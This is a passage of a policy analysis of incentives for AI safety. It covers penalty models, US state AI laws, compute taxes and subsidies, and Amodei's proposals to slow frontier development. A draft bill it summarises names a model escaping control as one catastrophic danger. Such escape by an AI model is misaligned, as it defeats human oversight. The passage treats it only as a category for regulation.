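A binding rule means that a technique no longer has to pay for itself. Let *F* be the expected penalty for going without the technique, or the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it. The company now adopts the technique if

*V* − *C* + *F* > *R*.

A rule also protects the companies that comply. In the earlier example of a technique that delays releases, each company earned $15 million more by skipping it, whatever its rival did. An expected penalty of $16 million for skipping it makes both adopt it. Each still pays the $5 million cost, but neither loses customers to a less careful competitor. This makes the uneven-adoption argument much weaker, because the reckless company has to slow down too.

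Most American AI laws so far require companies to disclose information but let them choose their own safeguards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The table compares these laws with the main voluntary agreement, using details from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Tam's *United States*, an overview of the emerging rules.

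| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and reports on models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
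| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026 | None that are legally binding |

A company could comply with much of this by publishing an unambitious framework and following it, so these laws add little to *F* for any particular alignment technique. They are more likely to raise *V*, by showing customers, insurers and courts which companies have had serious failures. One of New York's rules may reveal more than the rest because it covers companies' internal use of AI, which customers can't see and which is where AI speeds up AI research. Large developers must regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from this use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

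The fines are small for a large developer. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in about $3 million in revenue every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more.

Companies can also weaken a rule before it passes. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. California has since moved towards stricter requirements. In November 2026 it published recommendations for legislation on safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and state powers to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. These proposals were not yet binding.

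The White House Accord doesn't change the companies' incentives. In the example above, each company would still earn $15 million more by breaking its promise. A voluntary agreement can help in a narrower set of cases, where each company would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the others to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes such cases in its middle range, but even there the companies need a way to tell whether a rival is cheating.

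### Raising the price of computing power

Governments could also make computing power more expensive, for example by taxing it. Jensen and colleagues worked out when this would make AI safer. In their model, if a company multiplies both its safety budget and its performance budget by *c*, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of

*c*^(α − θβ).

Dearer computing power shrinks both budgets, so *c* is below 1. The odds then improve if θβ is greater than α, or

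θ > α/β.

More expensive computing power helps when safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises. If α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Suppose a price rise leads a company with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1) to cut both budgets to a quarter. Its chance rises to about 95% when θ = 2 but falls to about 86% when θ = 0.5. Companies can also change how they divide their budgets, but the same condition held when Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for two identical companies.

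Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ, so a government can't be sure whether a tax would help or harm. The model also treats computing power as the only input, but a company might respond to a tax by hiring more researchers or designing more efficient models. A tax in one country could help competitors in another.

A government might instead subsidise one company. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes disaster almost impossible, because the company's rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, even if it goes to the more careful company, because the rival may take more risks to keep up. Helping the more careful company reliably improves safety only if its rival is much less worried about disaster. When safety becomes much harder as performance rises, helping the leader is safer in the model than helping the laggard. These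 subsidies also concentrate power in one company, a danger the model leaves out.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the researchers, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that subsidies with conditions look better. One example is a discount for companies that pass a safety audit, which would add directly to the value of a safety technique. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were about $18.8 billion in nine months, so a 1% discount would have been worth about $188 million, far more than New York's largest fine. The audit would have to measure the right kind of safety, or the government would be paying companies to fix faults that customers already notice.

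### Proposals to slow down together

Anthropic's change of view seriously challenges the idea that self-interest will be enough. The company has long tried to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others compete with it on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must now also improve capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

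Recruits can also reward safety in such a race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei, who says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then usually took more interest in the practice. Zvi likes the effect but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate and that its own pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race.

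In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, was about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, who signed it, wanted the labs to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

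Under Amodei's September plan, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards and pace, and governments would seek agreement with China. On November 30 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), setting out principles for a law for the most advanced developers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and having labs prove their safeguards before each new step.

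One of Amodei's principles targets the use of AI to build better AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before developers could use it to advance the next one, except for safety work. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times faster. A wait of *w* days then delays its successor by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days,

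as long as the work takes longer than the wait. With a twofold speed-up, a 90-day wait costs 45 days. With a tenfold speed-up it costs 81, so the rule slows development most when AI is accelerating it most. If safety researchers also work twice as fast, they get the equivalent of 180 days' work done during the wait, compared with 90 for their colleagues in capability research.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. With a twofold speed-up, it would set the company back a week. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, so competitors can't rely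 on them to last.

Another principle would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In Trammell's model, a rule that requires a 90% chance of survival would limit *C* to about a tenth of *S*. More safety work would still lead to more capable AI, but the risk would stay at 10% instead of rising. The rule would also give companies a commercial reason to improve safety, because they would have to do so before releasing their next product. Under a fixed cap on capability, developers can't trade safety improvements for more capability, so the improvements reduce risk by their full amount. But a fixed cap also gives up the benefits of better AI, even once it is safe. Amodei hasn't proposed specific thresholds, and a regulator would need much better safety tests than developers had in 2026.

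Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of losses above $1 billion or over 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Such a law could stop a plainly dangerous release but would do little to control the general pace of development. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei argues in his later essay that states should be free to demand more than federal law does.

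David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. Limiting the law to the largest developers answers part of this objection. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones people can download and change, and an exemption for small companies would leave some of those models uncovered.

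A coordinated slowdown also faces political obstacles. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. Several bipartisan bills would make safety measures mandatory, but as of late November Congress had passed none of them. Amodei acknowledges that an agreement with China could also be violated in secret.

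If companies agree to slow down without a law requiring it, they may violate antitrust rules, which normally forbid competitors to agree on how much they produce. Amodei suggested limited exemptions for safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Officials are also sceptical, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that existing guidance allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats but doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A law that sets the pace for everyone would avoid most of this problem, because companies wouldn't need to make a deal with each other.

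The exception for safety work would weaken even a well-enforced waiting period. Many alignment techniques also make models more capable, so a company could keep improving its next product and call the work safety research. A regulator would need something like Hendrycks and Mazeika's test to decide which projects qualify, and access to the company's own measurements to check the answer.
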